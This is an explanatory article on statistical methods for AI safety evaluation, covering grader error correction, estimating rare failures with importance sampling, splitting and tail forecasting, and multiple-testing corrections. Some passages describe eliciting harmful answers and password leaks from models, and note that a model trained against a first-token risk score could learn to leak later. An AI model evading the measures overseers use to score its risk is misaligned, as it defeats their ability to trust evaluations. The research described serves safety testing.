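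Lee and colleagues derived a condition for when human labels are better used to calibrate a grader than to estimate the failure rate directly. For a grader that is 99.9% accurate on both failures and harmless results and can grade unlimited attempts, the condition holds only if the failure rate is above about 0.1%. None of the seven AI graders they checked against this condition met it on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of people's preferences between models' answers, though a weaker grader met it on an easier benchmark.

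### Failures that nobody flagged

Reviewers can avoid the unstable subtraction by checking every flagged case. In the example, they would check 1,100 results and find all 100 real failures, but only because the grader has perfect sensitivity. If it missed 20 of the 100 failures, reviewers would confirm the other 80 and could not tell from the flagged cases that any were missing.

To find failures the grader missed, reviewers have to check unflagged results, where failures are even rarer. A random sample of 1,000 from the roughly 999,000 unflagged results would probably contain none of the 20 missed failures. By the rule of three, reviewers could then conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the grader had missed fewer than about 3,000 failures.

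*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports an example of this difficulty. The researchers used automated scanners to look for violations in transcripts, and aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. This sample contained many more flagged transcripts than a random one would, but they still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their confidence intervals for the scanners' sensitivity were wide.

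A sample like this also needs weights, because flagged transcripts might make up half of it but only a tiny share of the whole test. Each reviewed transcript has to be weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* uses such weights to estimate graders' error rates.

Testers can also plant known failures among the results and count how many the grader flags. Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays unbiased when failures are more common in the human-labelled set than in the test, provided the grader is equally accurate on both. That condition fails if the planted failures are easier to spot than the real ones.

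### Intervals that include the grader's mistakes

An ordinary confidence interval around the flagged rate ignores uncertainty about the grader. Lee and colleagues add it to the variance of the corrected rate. Written for failures, their formula is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless results and failures that people have labelled. Grading more attempts shrinks only the term that contains n. When p is small, uncertainty about the specificity soon dominates.

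In one set of simulations, the grader misjudged 30% of one kind of answer and 10% of the other. With 1,000 graded answers and 200 human labels, the new intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true rate.

Their method also adds one correct and one incorrect judgement to each calibration count, so that a grader with no errors in a small sample isn't treated as infallible. If the grader raises no false alarms on 100 harmless results, uncertainty about its specificity still adds about 1.9 percentage points on each side of the estimate, which is too much to check whether the failure rate is below a limit of 1%. With no false alarms on 10,000 harmless results, it adds 0.02 points, twice a failure rate of one in 10,000.

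*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a pass-or-fail test. The test uses a small set of human labels to convert the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the flagged rate, then makes the second limit stricter to allow for errors in the conversion. In simulations with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 graded results, the test kept the risk of passing an unsafe model near 5%. It had less power than a test in which the grader's error rates were known exactly.

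Feng and colleagues warn that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures. If a grader raises no false alarms in the calibration set, their formula treats the grader's false-alarm rate as exactly zero, just as the usual interval has zero width when there are no failures. They suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds for such cases. They also advise testers to choose the grader using separate data. Pre-registration can fix that choice in advance.

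### Graders that treat systems differently

Comparing two systems' failure rates is valid only if the grader makes similar errors on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rates average 60% and 46% because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. They also cite a real case in which graders often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models.

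When failures are rare, a small difference in the grader's specificity between two systems can look like a difference in their failure rates. Suppose both systems fail once in 10,000 attempts, and the grader's specificity is 99.9% on one and 99.8% on the other. In 100,000 attempts on each, the grader will flag about 110 failures for the first system and 210 for the second. A standard test would find this difference highly significant even though the systems fail equally often, and running more attempts would make it more significant.

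Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when testers calibrate a grader once and apply the same correction to two models. Fiedler measures a grader's quality by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect grader scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. On a set of biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. When J differs between models, sharing the calibration can reverse a comparison, and here it produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

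Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model before trusting a corrected comparison. This is good advice, but a high J is not enough when failures are rare. The grader with perfect sensitivity and 99.9% specificity has a J of 0.999, yet when the failure rate is one in 10,000, ten of every eleven flags are false alarms.

An AI grader that agrees closely with human raters can still give misleading results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that running statistical tests on AI graders' raw scores inflates the number of false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", because a small but consistent bias can still produce a statistically significant difference.

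Arawjo instead uses prediction-powered inference, which estimates the grader's bias from a small human-labelled sample and uses that estimate to correct the results for the whole test. The accompanying software requires at least 15 human labels before it reports any statistics. Measuring a rare failure takes far more labels, because if the failure rate is one in 10,000, even 1,000 randomly chosen results have a 90% chance of containing no failures. Lee and colleagues show that the standard version of this method assumes failures are equally common in the labelled sample and the test, so adding known failures to the sample would bias its estimates.

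## Can a rare failure be measured with fewer attempts?

Counting rare failures directly takes many attempts because almost all of them succeed. If the payment agent sends one ordinary payment in 100,000 to the wrong account, testers need about ten million attempts to see 100 failures, the number required for a relative standard error of 10%.

Evaluators can reach the same precision with far fewer attempts if they test the agent mainly on inputs that make it fail, then correct the estimate for that choice. They can also measure how close the agent comes to failing on each input and extrapolate from the inputs where it comes closest.

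### Sampling where failures are common

Suppose the agent fails only on invoices that list two account numbers. One invoice in 10,000 does, and the agent pays the wrong account on 10% of them, so the overall failure rate is one in 100,000. If testers draw 1,000 invoices from this group alone, they will see about 100 failures. Each of these invoices is 10,000 times as likely to appear in the test as in ordinary use, so the testers give each failure a weight of 1/10,000. Their estimate is 100 × 1/10,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in 100,000.

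Statisticians call this method importance sampling. If P(x) is the probability of drawing input x in ordinary use and Q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimate from n draws is

(1/n) × [f(x₁)P(x₁)/Q(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)P(xₙ)/Q(xₙ)]

where f is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't. Over many repeated tests, the estimate averages out to the true rate, provided that Q gives some probability to every input on which the agent can fail.

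When all failures have the same weight, the relative standard error is √((1 − s)/(sn)), where n is the number of draws and s is the share that fail. If 10% of 1,000 draws fail, this error is 9.5%, about the same as after ten million direct attempts.

Testers can also apply the method to a model's outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each one at random, so the same prompt might lead to a failure once in a million runs. Testers can draw outputs from an altered copy of the model that fails more often. They then weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences build up. If the original model gives each of 500 tokens a probability 2% higher than the copy does, the weight is 1.02^500, or about 20,000.

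### Failures that the sampling never reaches

Suppose the agent fails on another one in 100,000 payments, for a reason that nobody suspects and that is unrelated to two account numbers. The true failure rate is then two in 100,000, but testers who draw only two-account invoices will still estimate one in 100,000, and more draws will narrow the confidence interval around that wrong estimate.

Sampling the second kind of failure too rarely is almost as bad. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate two sources of error in a formula for the variance. Dividing it by the square of the true rate gives

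relative variance = [(1 − s) + D]/(sn)

where D measures how unevenly the test has amplified different failures. It is zero if the test has made every failure more likely by the same factor.

If 10% of draws produce the first kind of failure and 0.1% produce the second, D is about 24.5. The relative standard error after 1,000 draws is then 50%, compared with about 9% if D were zero. But 37% of such tests will contain no failure of the second kind. In those tests, all the observed failures will have the same weight, and the testers will report a relative standard error of about 9.5% around an estimate that is half the true rate. Yang and colleagues warn that testers can't tell from the weights they observe whether they have missed other ways of failing.

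A partial remedy is to draw some inputs as they come in ordinary use. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, use this "defensive sampling" for 10%, 30% or 50% of their final sampling mixture. With 10% ordinary draws, no weight can exceed 10, and every kind of failure has some chance of appearing, though that chance may be tiny. If 100 of the 1,000 invoices are ordinary ones, 99.9% of such tests will still contain no failure of the unsuspected kind. In the remaining 0.1%, a single failure with a weight of 10 will push the estimate up to about 1%, 500 times the true rate. The method is right on average only because these rare overestimates balance the usual underestimate.

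The large weights also magnify a grader's false alarms. A grader with 99.9% specificity has about a 10% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the 100 ordinary invoices, and each such flag adds a percentage point to the estimate. Reviewers can check every flag by hand because there will be only about 90, whereas ten million direct attempts with the same grader would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

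### Learning where to sample

Testers seldom know in advance which inputs cause failures. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find them. The program first draws inputs uniformly and notes which features appear in the failures, then makes those features somewhat more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, it draws a final sample and weights the results.

They tested three fairly small models on nine templates for school mathematics problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differed in names and numbers. Each model answered a problem several times, and a wrong majority answer counted as a failure. The failures were highly concentrated. On one template, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b-low, an OpenAI model with its reasoning effort set to low, came from versions that contained the fraction 2/7.

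The largest reduction in attempts was by a factor of 156, counting the attempts that the program used for learning. This was for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template where 81% of failures involved the number 35. But across the 17 pairs of model and template with the largest number of answers per vote and 10% defensive sampling, the median reduction was by a factor of 4.6, and one pair had no reduction.

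Voting accounts for much of the difference. On the template with the 156-fold saving, the saving fell to 1.06-fold when the vote was over four of the model's answers instead of 16. A vote over many answers filters out random slips and leaves the errors the model makes consistently, which are easier to find. Kim and colleagues warn that the method may work less well without voting, or when failures are spread widely. A user who receives a single answer also faces the random slips, so the failure rate after voting understates that user's risk.

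The study's title refers to 99.999% reliability, but the failure rates it compares on one template are 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%. The program uses only failures to adjust its sampling, so if a round contains none, the sampling stays the same in the next round. At a true rate of one in 100,000, even a first round of 100,000 draws may well find no failures. For the pairs in which a model never failed, Kim and colleagues reported an upper limit of 0.00053%, which is the ordinary exact bound for a million attempts without a failure.

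Yang and colleagues' method, iterative unalignment, doesn't need examples of failures to learn from. It trains a copy of the model to make failures more likely, guided by a substitute signal that is easier to measure. For the payment agent, the signal might be the probability that the agent issues any payment, since it can't pay the wrong account without issuing one. A penalty limits how far the copy drifts from the original and how much it concentrates on a few easy ways to fail.

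They tested it on more than 300 rare events in the outputs of two small language models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They already had reliable estimates of each event's probability, some as low as one in a billion. For the simplest events, in which particular tokens appeared in the output, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling when the probability was below one in ten million. That figure accounts for training the copy.

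The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples each from the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error for events this rare averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. An estimate of one in ten million would be compatible with true rates from about one in 600,000 to one in 160 million. That may be precise enough to decide whether a failure deserves attention, but not to compare two similar systems.

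It is more important for the signal to cover every kind of failure than to exclude harmless outputs. Harmless outputs waste draws, but the final count excludes them. If the signal leaves out some failures, however, the copy becomes less likely to produce them, and the penalty can't correct for that. For example, if the agent could also lose money by approving someone else's transfer, a signal based on issuing payments would leave out that failure.

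Testers can combine several altered distributions instead of relying on one. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample from versions of a model's output distribution that favour unusual outputs to different degrees. They demonstrate the approach by estimating how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. The denominator of each weight averages an output's probability over all the versions, so the output needs a reasonable probability under only one of them. However, their sampler creates each new output by rewriting part of an existing one, so it can get stuck near outputs it has already produced. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, it never produced the rarer events, those with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

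### Breaking a rare failure into steps

Multilevel splitting replaces one tiny probability with a product of larger ones. It needs a score that measures how close an attempt comes to failure. If L₁, L₂ and so on are rising thresholds and the last one, L_K, marks a failure, then

Pr(failure) = Pr(score ≥ L₁) × Pr(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(score ≥ L_K | score ≥ L_(K−1))

A failure rate of one in 100,000 could be split into five steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The program starts with 1,000 random inputs, discards the 90% with the lowest scores, and copies the survivors until it has 1,000 again. It then varies the copies at random, keeping their scores above the cutoff, and repeats the process. If the 1,000 inputs at each step were independent, the relative standard error would be √(5 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)), or 21%. Direct counting would need about 2.2 million attempts to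 get the same relative standard error.

In practice, the copies stay related to one another, and varying them takes extra work. The program can also miss a kind of failure if none of the original 1,000 inputs lies near it and all the inputs around it have low scores, because later steps are then unlikely to reach it.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, which can be varied more smoothly than words. This requires a mathematical description of typical activations, and any mismatch between that description and the model's real activations biases the estimate.

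*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that copies some responses and drops others while the model is still writing them. Suppose a program has 1,000 half-written responses, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look as if they might end badly. The program copies those ten until there are 500, and thins the other 990 to 500. Each group keeps its total weight, so each response in the first group now has a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002, and each response in the second has a weight of 0.99/500, or 0.00198. The model then continues all 1,000, and the program regroups them at the next checkpoint.

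Every word still comes from the original model, so the estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups. Compared with direct sampling, good groups make the estimate more precise and bad ones make it less precise. In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and the rare event was a continuation that a classifier scored as highly toxic. Grouping the drafts by the model's activations at first and by toxicity later was, in its best version, 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by toxicity throughout was only 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling, and grouping at random was 0.18 times as efficient.

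The best version's estimates averaged 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 runs, within 5% of the reference value of 1.24 in 100,000. But the standard deviation between runs was 2.00 in 100,000, so a single run of 14,336 samples gives a poor estimate of the rate. The reference value is also uncertain because it comes from 1,048,576 direct samples, which must have included only 13 failures. Its exact 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000, too wide to confirm that any method is accurate to within 5%.

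Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when testers change the definition of failure. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling and reused the same outputs. The true failure rate under this wider definition was about 29 in 100,000. Two importance-sampling methods gave estimates about 60% too low because they had concentrated on failures under the original definition and missed some that met only the wider one. The weighted ensembles that used activations were within about 2% of the true rate.

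### Scoring estimates of very small probabilities

Researchers can check such methods only on events whose true probability they know. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton made an early comparison in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), using methods that estimate how often a random input would make a chosen token the model's top choice. Two of the methods searched for inputs that did so and reweighted them. Parulekar and Liu report that for the rarest tokens these two methods often find no such input and therefore return an estimate of zero.

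Another of Wu and Hilton's methods works with activations instead. It splits each activation into a part that favours the chosen token and a remainder, then combines each of these parts with every remainder. A thousand inputs yield a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the inputs did. The method treats the two parts as independent, and Parulekar and Liu find that it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events because the two parts are often dependent.

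Wu and Hilton scored each estimate e of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

An estimate ten times too low receives a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. That asymmetry suits safety testing, but an estimate of zero receives an infinite loss. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which testers wouldn't have in practice.

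Parulekar and Liu's alternative adds up the cost of an error along the range between the true probability and the estimate:

loss = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = e

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. Values of α above 1.5 penalise underestimates more than overestimates, and values below 1.5 do the reverse. With α at 2 and ε at zero, the formula gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

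The best method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized relative to overestimates. With roughly equal penalties, Parulekar and Liu's splitting method did better than the strongest alternative on tiny models with one and four layers, and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method could score best because its estimates were too high. A regulator looking for catastrophic failures might prefer that bias, but a company using the estimates to decide which failures to fix first would not.

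### Forecasting from near misses

A count of failures treats all harmless responses alike, even if one prompt would draw a harmful response one time in ten and another one time in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference to predict failures that haven't happened yet. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the behaviour. Testers can estimate this by running the prompt many times or, for one exact output, calculate it from the model's token probabilities in a single pass.

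The worst prompts create much of the risk, so Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst prompt will be when the model receives many more of them. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, the upper tails of many distributions approach a shape called Gumbel. For such a tail, the share S of prompts that score above ψ follows an approximately straight line on a logarithmic scale:

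ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line, whose slope a is negative, to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores. On the extended line, one prompt in n exceeds a score of −(ln n + b)/a. Reversing the conversion turns that score into an elicitation probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the line gives the one-in-100 prompt an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 prompt 10⁻⁴. Equal steps on the ψ scale multiply the exponent by a constant factor, which here is two-thirds (from −6 to −4). The forecast is 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the one-in-10,000 prompt and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for the one-in-100,000 prompt. The testers can forecast that the worst of 100,000 prompts will elicit a failure about once in 60 tries, even though they have never seen one.

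The same line can forecast what share of prompts will exceed some threshold, or the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each prompt once. That chance can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous, because small risks add up over many prompts.

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 types of harmful information and calculated the probability that a model would give a specific harmful answer to each prompt. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest among 90,000, 86% of forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. By comparison, if 900 attempts produced no failures, the rule of three would only show that 90,000 more should produce fewer than about 300 failures on average.

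Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

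The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. They are therefore more likely to give a developer a false alarm than false reassurance, but they are still too low too often to serve as upper bounds. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make.

A specific answer is also an imperfect measure of harm, because a model can convey the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's responses and checked them for a telling keyword. The forecasts' average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

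In every experiment, the test prompts came from the same source as the deployment prompts. The largest deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, since checking a forecast for a billion prompts would have been too expensive. Jones and colleagues expect forecasting at that scale to take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But a forecast for a billion prompts would extend the line four orders of magnitude beyond 90,000, and there are no data to show whether it stays straight over that range.

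### Why the line can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, break the forecast error into parts:

forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + a remainder

The rank term is noise from which prompts happened to be in the test, and its distribution is the same for every model apart from scale. The usual plotting method treats the highest scores as slightly more common than they typically are, which tilts the line upwards. With ten scores and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the forecast is too high on average even when the tail is straight. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of forecasts were too low.

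The curvature term depends on the model. The forecast is too low if the scores rise faster than a straight line as prompts become rarer, and too high if they level off.

The occupancy term arises when deployment includes a dangerous kind of prompt that the test missed. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of this kind. A test of 900 prompts has a 91% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 90,000 will contain about nine. If the test contains none, all ten points on the line describe ordinary prompts, and no fit to them can reveal the dangerous kind.

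Schwarzer and Niekum looked for such errors in 85,601 real user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic. Their risk score was the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and repeated each forecast 200 times with different prompts. For every model, the typical forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true value was 5 to 246 times the median forecast, and this ratio showed no consistent trend as models grew larger.

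These tests fitted the line to 44 prompts, far fewer than the 900 in Jones and colleagues' main example. The factors describe the worst deployment size for each model. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried other scores on real conversations, using 5,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 50,000, and the average forecast was too high for four of five scores, including response length. They suspect that three of those scores have a natural ceiling, which the line extends past. Testers therefore can't assume that the forecast errs on the safe side, or correct it with one standard adjustment.

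### Training a model to fail predictably

If common prompts carry no information about a rare kind of prompt, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They repeatedly divide a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast failures in the deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecasting error.

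Training a model to make the forecast accurate could make it more dangerous on ordinary prompts, until they were as risky as the rare ones. This happened in one run without safeguards, where the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main method therefore blocks any training signal that would raise a prompt's risk score.

In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially effective at extracting it, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords the model hadn't seen in training, the new training method reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, while training the model only to leak less reduced it less than sixfold. But in a navigation game with rare traps, the new method reduced the error 14-fold, about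 the same as ordinary training to play better.

Forecast accuracy can be misleading by itself, as the first attempts on the real toxic prompts show. The average improvement ranged from about 5-fold to 326-fold, depending on the model's size, but the models had stopped working. When Schwarzer and Niekum gave ordinary prompts to three of them, most replies consisted of asterisks. They don't count these runs as evidence for the method. A gentler version of the method reduced the squared error 3.2-fold, and the model still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

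Training against a risk score can also make the score a worse measure of risk. The password score covers only the first token of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model and found 388 leaks before training and none afterwards. They recommend checking for this problem with measurements not used in training.

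The method still needs large tests, because training requires risk scores for deployment-sized sets of prompts. It can save attempts only if developers later need many forecasts from small tests, and only for the kinds of prompts that training covered.

### What direct counting does not assume

A direct count is valid whatever the pattern of failures, as long as testers draw their attempts independently from the stated distribution and grade them correctly. A kind of failure that testers didn't suspect is as likely to turn up as an equally common one that they did.

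Importance sampling also requires testers to know how much more likely each draw is in the test than in ordinary use, and to give every important kind of failure a reasonable chance of appearing. Splitting needs a score that guides sampling towards all of those kinds of failure. A weighted ensemble is unbiased even without such a score, but may then be less precise than simply counting failures.

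Extrapolation relies on more assumptions, namely that the risk score tracks the real failure, that the straight-line trend in the tail of the scores continues far beyond the data, and that the test includes the kinds of input that will turn out worst.

Testers can use direct attempts to put an upper limit on the rate of failures they may have missed. Suppose they test the payment agent on 1,000 two-account invoices and estimate that this kind of failure affects one payment in 100,000. They then test it on 10,000 ordinary invoices and find no failures of any other kind. By the rule of three, all other kinds together could affect up to 30 payments in 100,000. To claim a lower limit, testers need more direct attempts or prior evidence that conservative Bayesian inference can use.

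## How do many benchmarks and ablations produce false positives?

Suppose the vendor of the payment agent wants to know which parts of its training make it safe. The vendor builds the agent on four language models. For each one, it removes six components of the training, one at a time, and compares the result with the full version. Researchers call this an ablation. With five benchmarks, there are 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 comparisons. If no component has any effect and each test has a 5% risk of a false positive, about six comparisons will be significant by chance.

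### The chance of at least one false positive

When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of not producing a false positive. Across m independent tests of this kind, the chance of no false positives is 0.95^m, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^m.

| Tests | Expected false positives | Chance of at least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 14% |
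| 6 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% |
| 60 | 3 | 95% |
| 120 | 6 | 99.8% |

This chance is the family-wise error rate. The family is the set of tests over which researchers control an error rate.

Comparisons that share prompts or models aren't independent. The average number of false positives stays the same, but they tend to occur together, so more studies have none and others have several. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Each model is in three of the six pairwise comparisons, so if it scores high by chance, all three are affected. At least one of the six tests was significant in 19.2% of 2,000 simulations, compared with 26.5% for independent tests.

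The vendor's ablations have the same structure, because all six comparisons on a benchmark use the same full version. If that version happens to fail unusually rarely, all six components will look useful. All six results would then reflect the same chance outcome, though a reader might take them as confirming one another.

### How many of the findings are false

The 5% level doesn't limit the share of findings that are false, which also depends on the tests' power and on how many of the tested effects are real. If a share r of the effects is real, the expected numbers of false and true findings give

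share of findings that are false ≈ 0.05(1 − r) / [0.05(1 − r) + r × power]

Suppose 12 of the vendor's 120 comparisons involve a real effect and each test has 80% power. On average, the vendor will find 9.6 of the real effects and get 5.4 false positives from the other 108 comparisons, so 36% of the findings will be false. At 13% power, the median that van Zwet and colleagues estimated for medical trials, the vendor will find only 1.6 real effects but still get 5.4 false positives, so 78% of the findings will be false.

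A stricter significance level removes most of the false positives but also loses real effects. If the vendor divides the 5% level by 120, it can expect fewer than 0.05 false positives. Tests designed for 80% power then have only about 23%, so the vendor can expect to find fewer than three of the 12 real effects.

### Three corrections on one set of p-values

Suppose the six ablations on one model and one benchmark give p-values of 0.001, 0.009, 0.012, 0.030, 0.045 and 0.40. Without correction, five of the six are significant.

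The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, here six, which gives a threshold of 0.0083. Only the ablation with a p-value of 0.001 is significant. The probability of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, 6 × 0.0083, or 5%, however the tests depend on one another.

Sture Holm's 1979 procedure gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many effects. The vendor compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The fourth p-value, 0.030, exceeds 0.05/3, so three ablations are significant. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose four of the six components have no effect. When the procedure reaches the first of those four, at least four tests remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/4.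 A false positive therefore requires at least one of the four p-values to be that small, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure has more power but allows more false positives. The vendor compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/6, starting from the largest. The first p-value at or below its threshold is significant, and so are all the smaller ones. The two largest, 0.40 and 0.045, are above their thresholds, but 0.030 is below 0.0333, so four ablations are significant.

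| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083, significant | 0.0083, significant | 0.0083, significant |
| 0.009 | 0.0083, not | 0.0100, significant | 0.0167, significant |
| 0.012 | 0.0083, not | 0.0125, significant | 0.0250, significant |
| 0.030 | 0.0083, not | 0.0167, not | 0.0333, significant |
| 0.045 | 0.0083, not | procedure has stopped | 0.0417, not |
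| 0.40 | 0.0083, not | procedure has stopped | 0.0500, not |

Many papers report adjusted p-values instead, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. For the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with M tests, *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, gives the formula

adjusted p(i) = the smallest value of p(j) × M/j over all j ≥ i

For the second p-value, 0.009 × 6/2 is 0.027, but 0.012 × 6/3 is only 0.024, so its adjusted value is 0.024.

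The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of significant results that are false (counted as zero when nothing is significant). This rate is an average over repeated studies. Controlling it doesn't limit the expected number of false findings in a list of a given length, although *Incoherent Values?* treats it as such a limit. If none of the effects is real, every significant result is false, but the procedure run at the 5% level still controls the rate because it produces significant results in at most 5% of studies.

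The choice of correction matters most for borderline results. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 21 comparisons of two training methods, all with p-values below 0.0001, so every one easily met the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0024. By contrast, *ProactBench* (2026) tested 36 correlations between benchmarks using the scores of only 16 models. In one group of six, three were significant both without correction and with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, but none were significant with the Holm correction.

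Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three was no longer significant in a different but equally defensible analysis, where its p-value was 0.0034 against a cut-off of 0.0033. The pairs that lost significance may still differ.

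Arawjo simulated eleven strategies, including no correction, for comparing 3 to 20 systems. On pass-or-fail data, Bonferroni distinguished the best system from all the others 21.0% of the time, Holm 21.9% and a procedure by Juliet Shaffer 22.8%. Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by using the logical links between hypotheses. If models A and B differ, model C can't be equal to both, so at most one of the two remaining hypotheses of no difference can be true. For three models, its thresholds are therefore 0.05/3, 0.05 and 0.05, while Holm's are 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05.

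Benjamini-Hochberg distinguished the best system 26.0% of the time, but it controls the false discovery rate rather than the family-wise error rate. Procedures that control the family-wise error rate gained little over Bonferroni, and a tester who needs more power would gain more by making more attempts than by switching among them.

Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf procedure for most tests with at least 30 items. This procedure resamples the data to estimate how strongly the comparisons depend on one another, but it can produce too many false positives when one outcome is rare. If any system has fewer than five instances of the rarer outcome, as will happen in most tests of rare failures, Arawjo advises using Shaffer's procedure for every comparison.

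### Which tests belong in one family

A multiple-testing correction depends on how many tests the researcher counts, and no formula determines that number. The claim the researcher wants to make is a useful guide. If the vendor would announce that "a component of our training improves safety" after a significant result on any one of 120 tests, the correction should count all 120.

Some claims that rest on many tests need no correction. Suppose a company will deploy the agent only if it passes separate tests on all five benchmarks, each with at most a 5% risk of passing an agent that exceeds the limit. An agent that exceeds the limit on one benchmark must still pass that benchmark's test, so its chance of deployment is at most 5%.

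Published studies differ in which tests they correct together. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested whether models refuse requests at different rates when cues in the prompt change. It applied Holm's procedure to 24 tests on harmful prompts and separately to 24 on harmless ones. This is reasonable if the two kinds of refusal are separate questions, but each family has its own 5% risk of at least one false positive, so the risk across both can approach 10%. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) corrected 408 comparisons together in its main analysis, but in another analysis it corrected each model's 22 comparisons separately.

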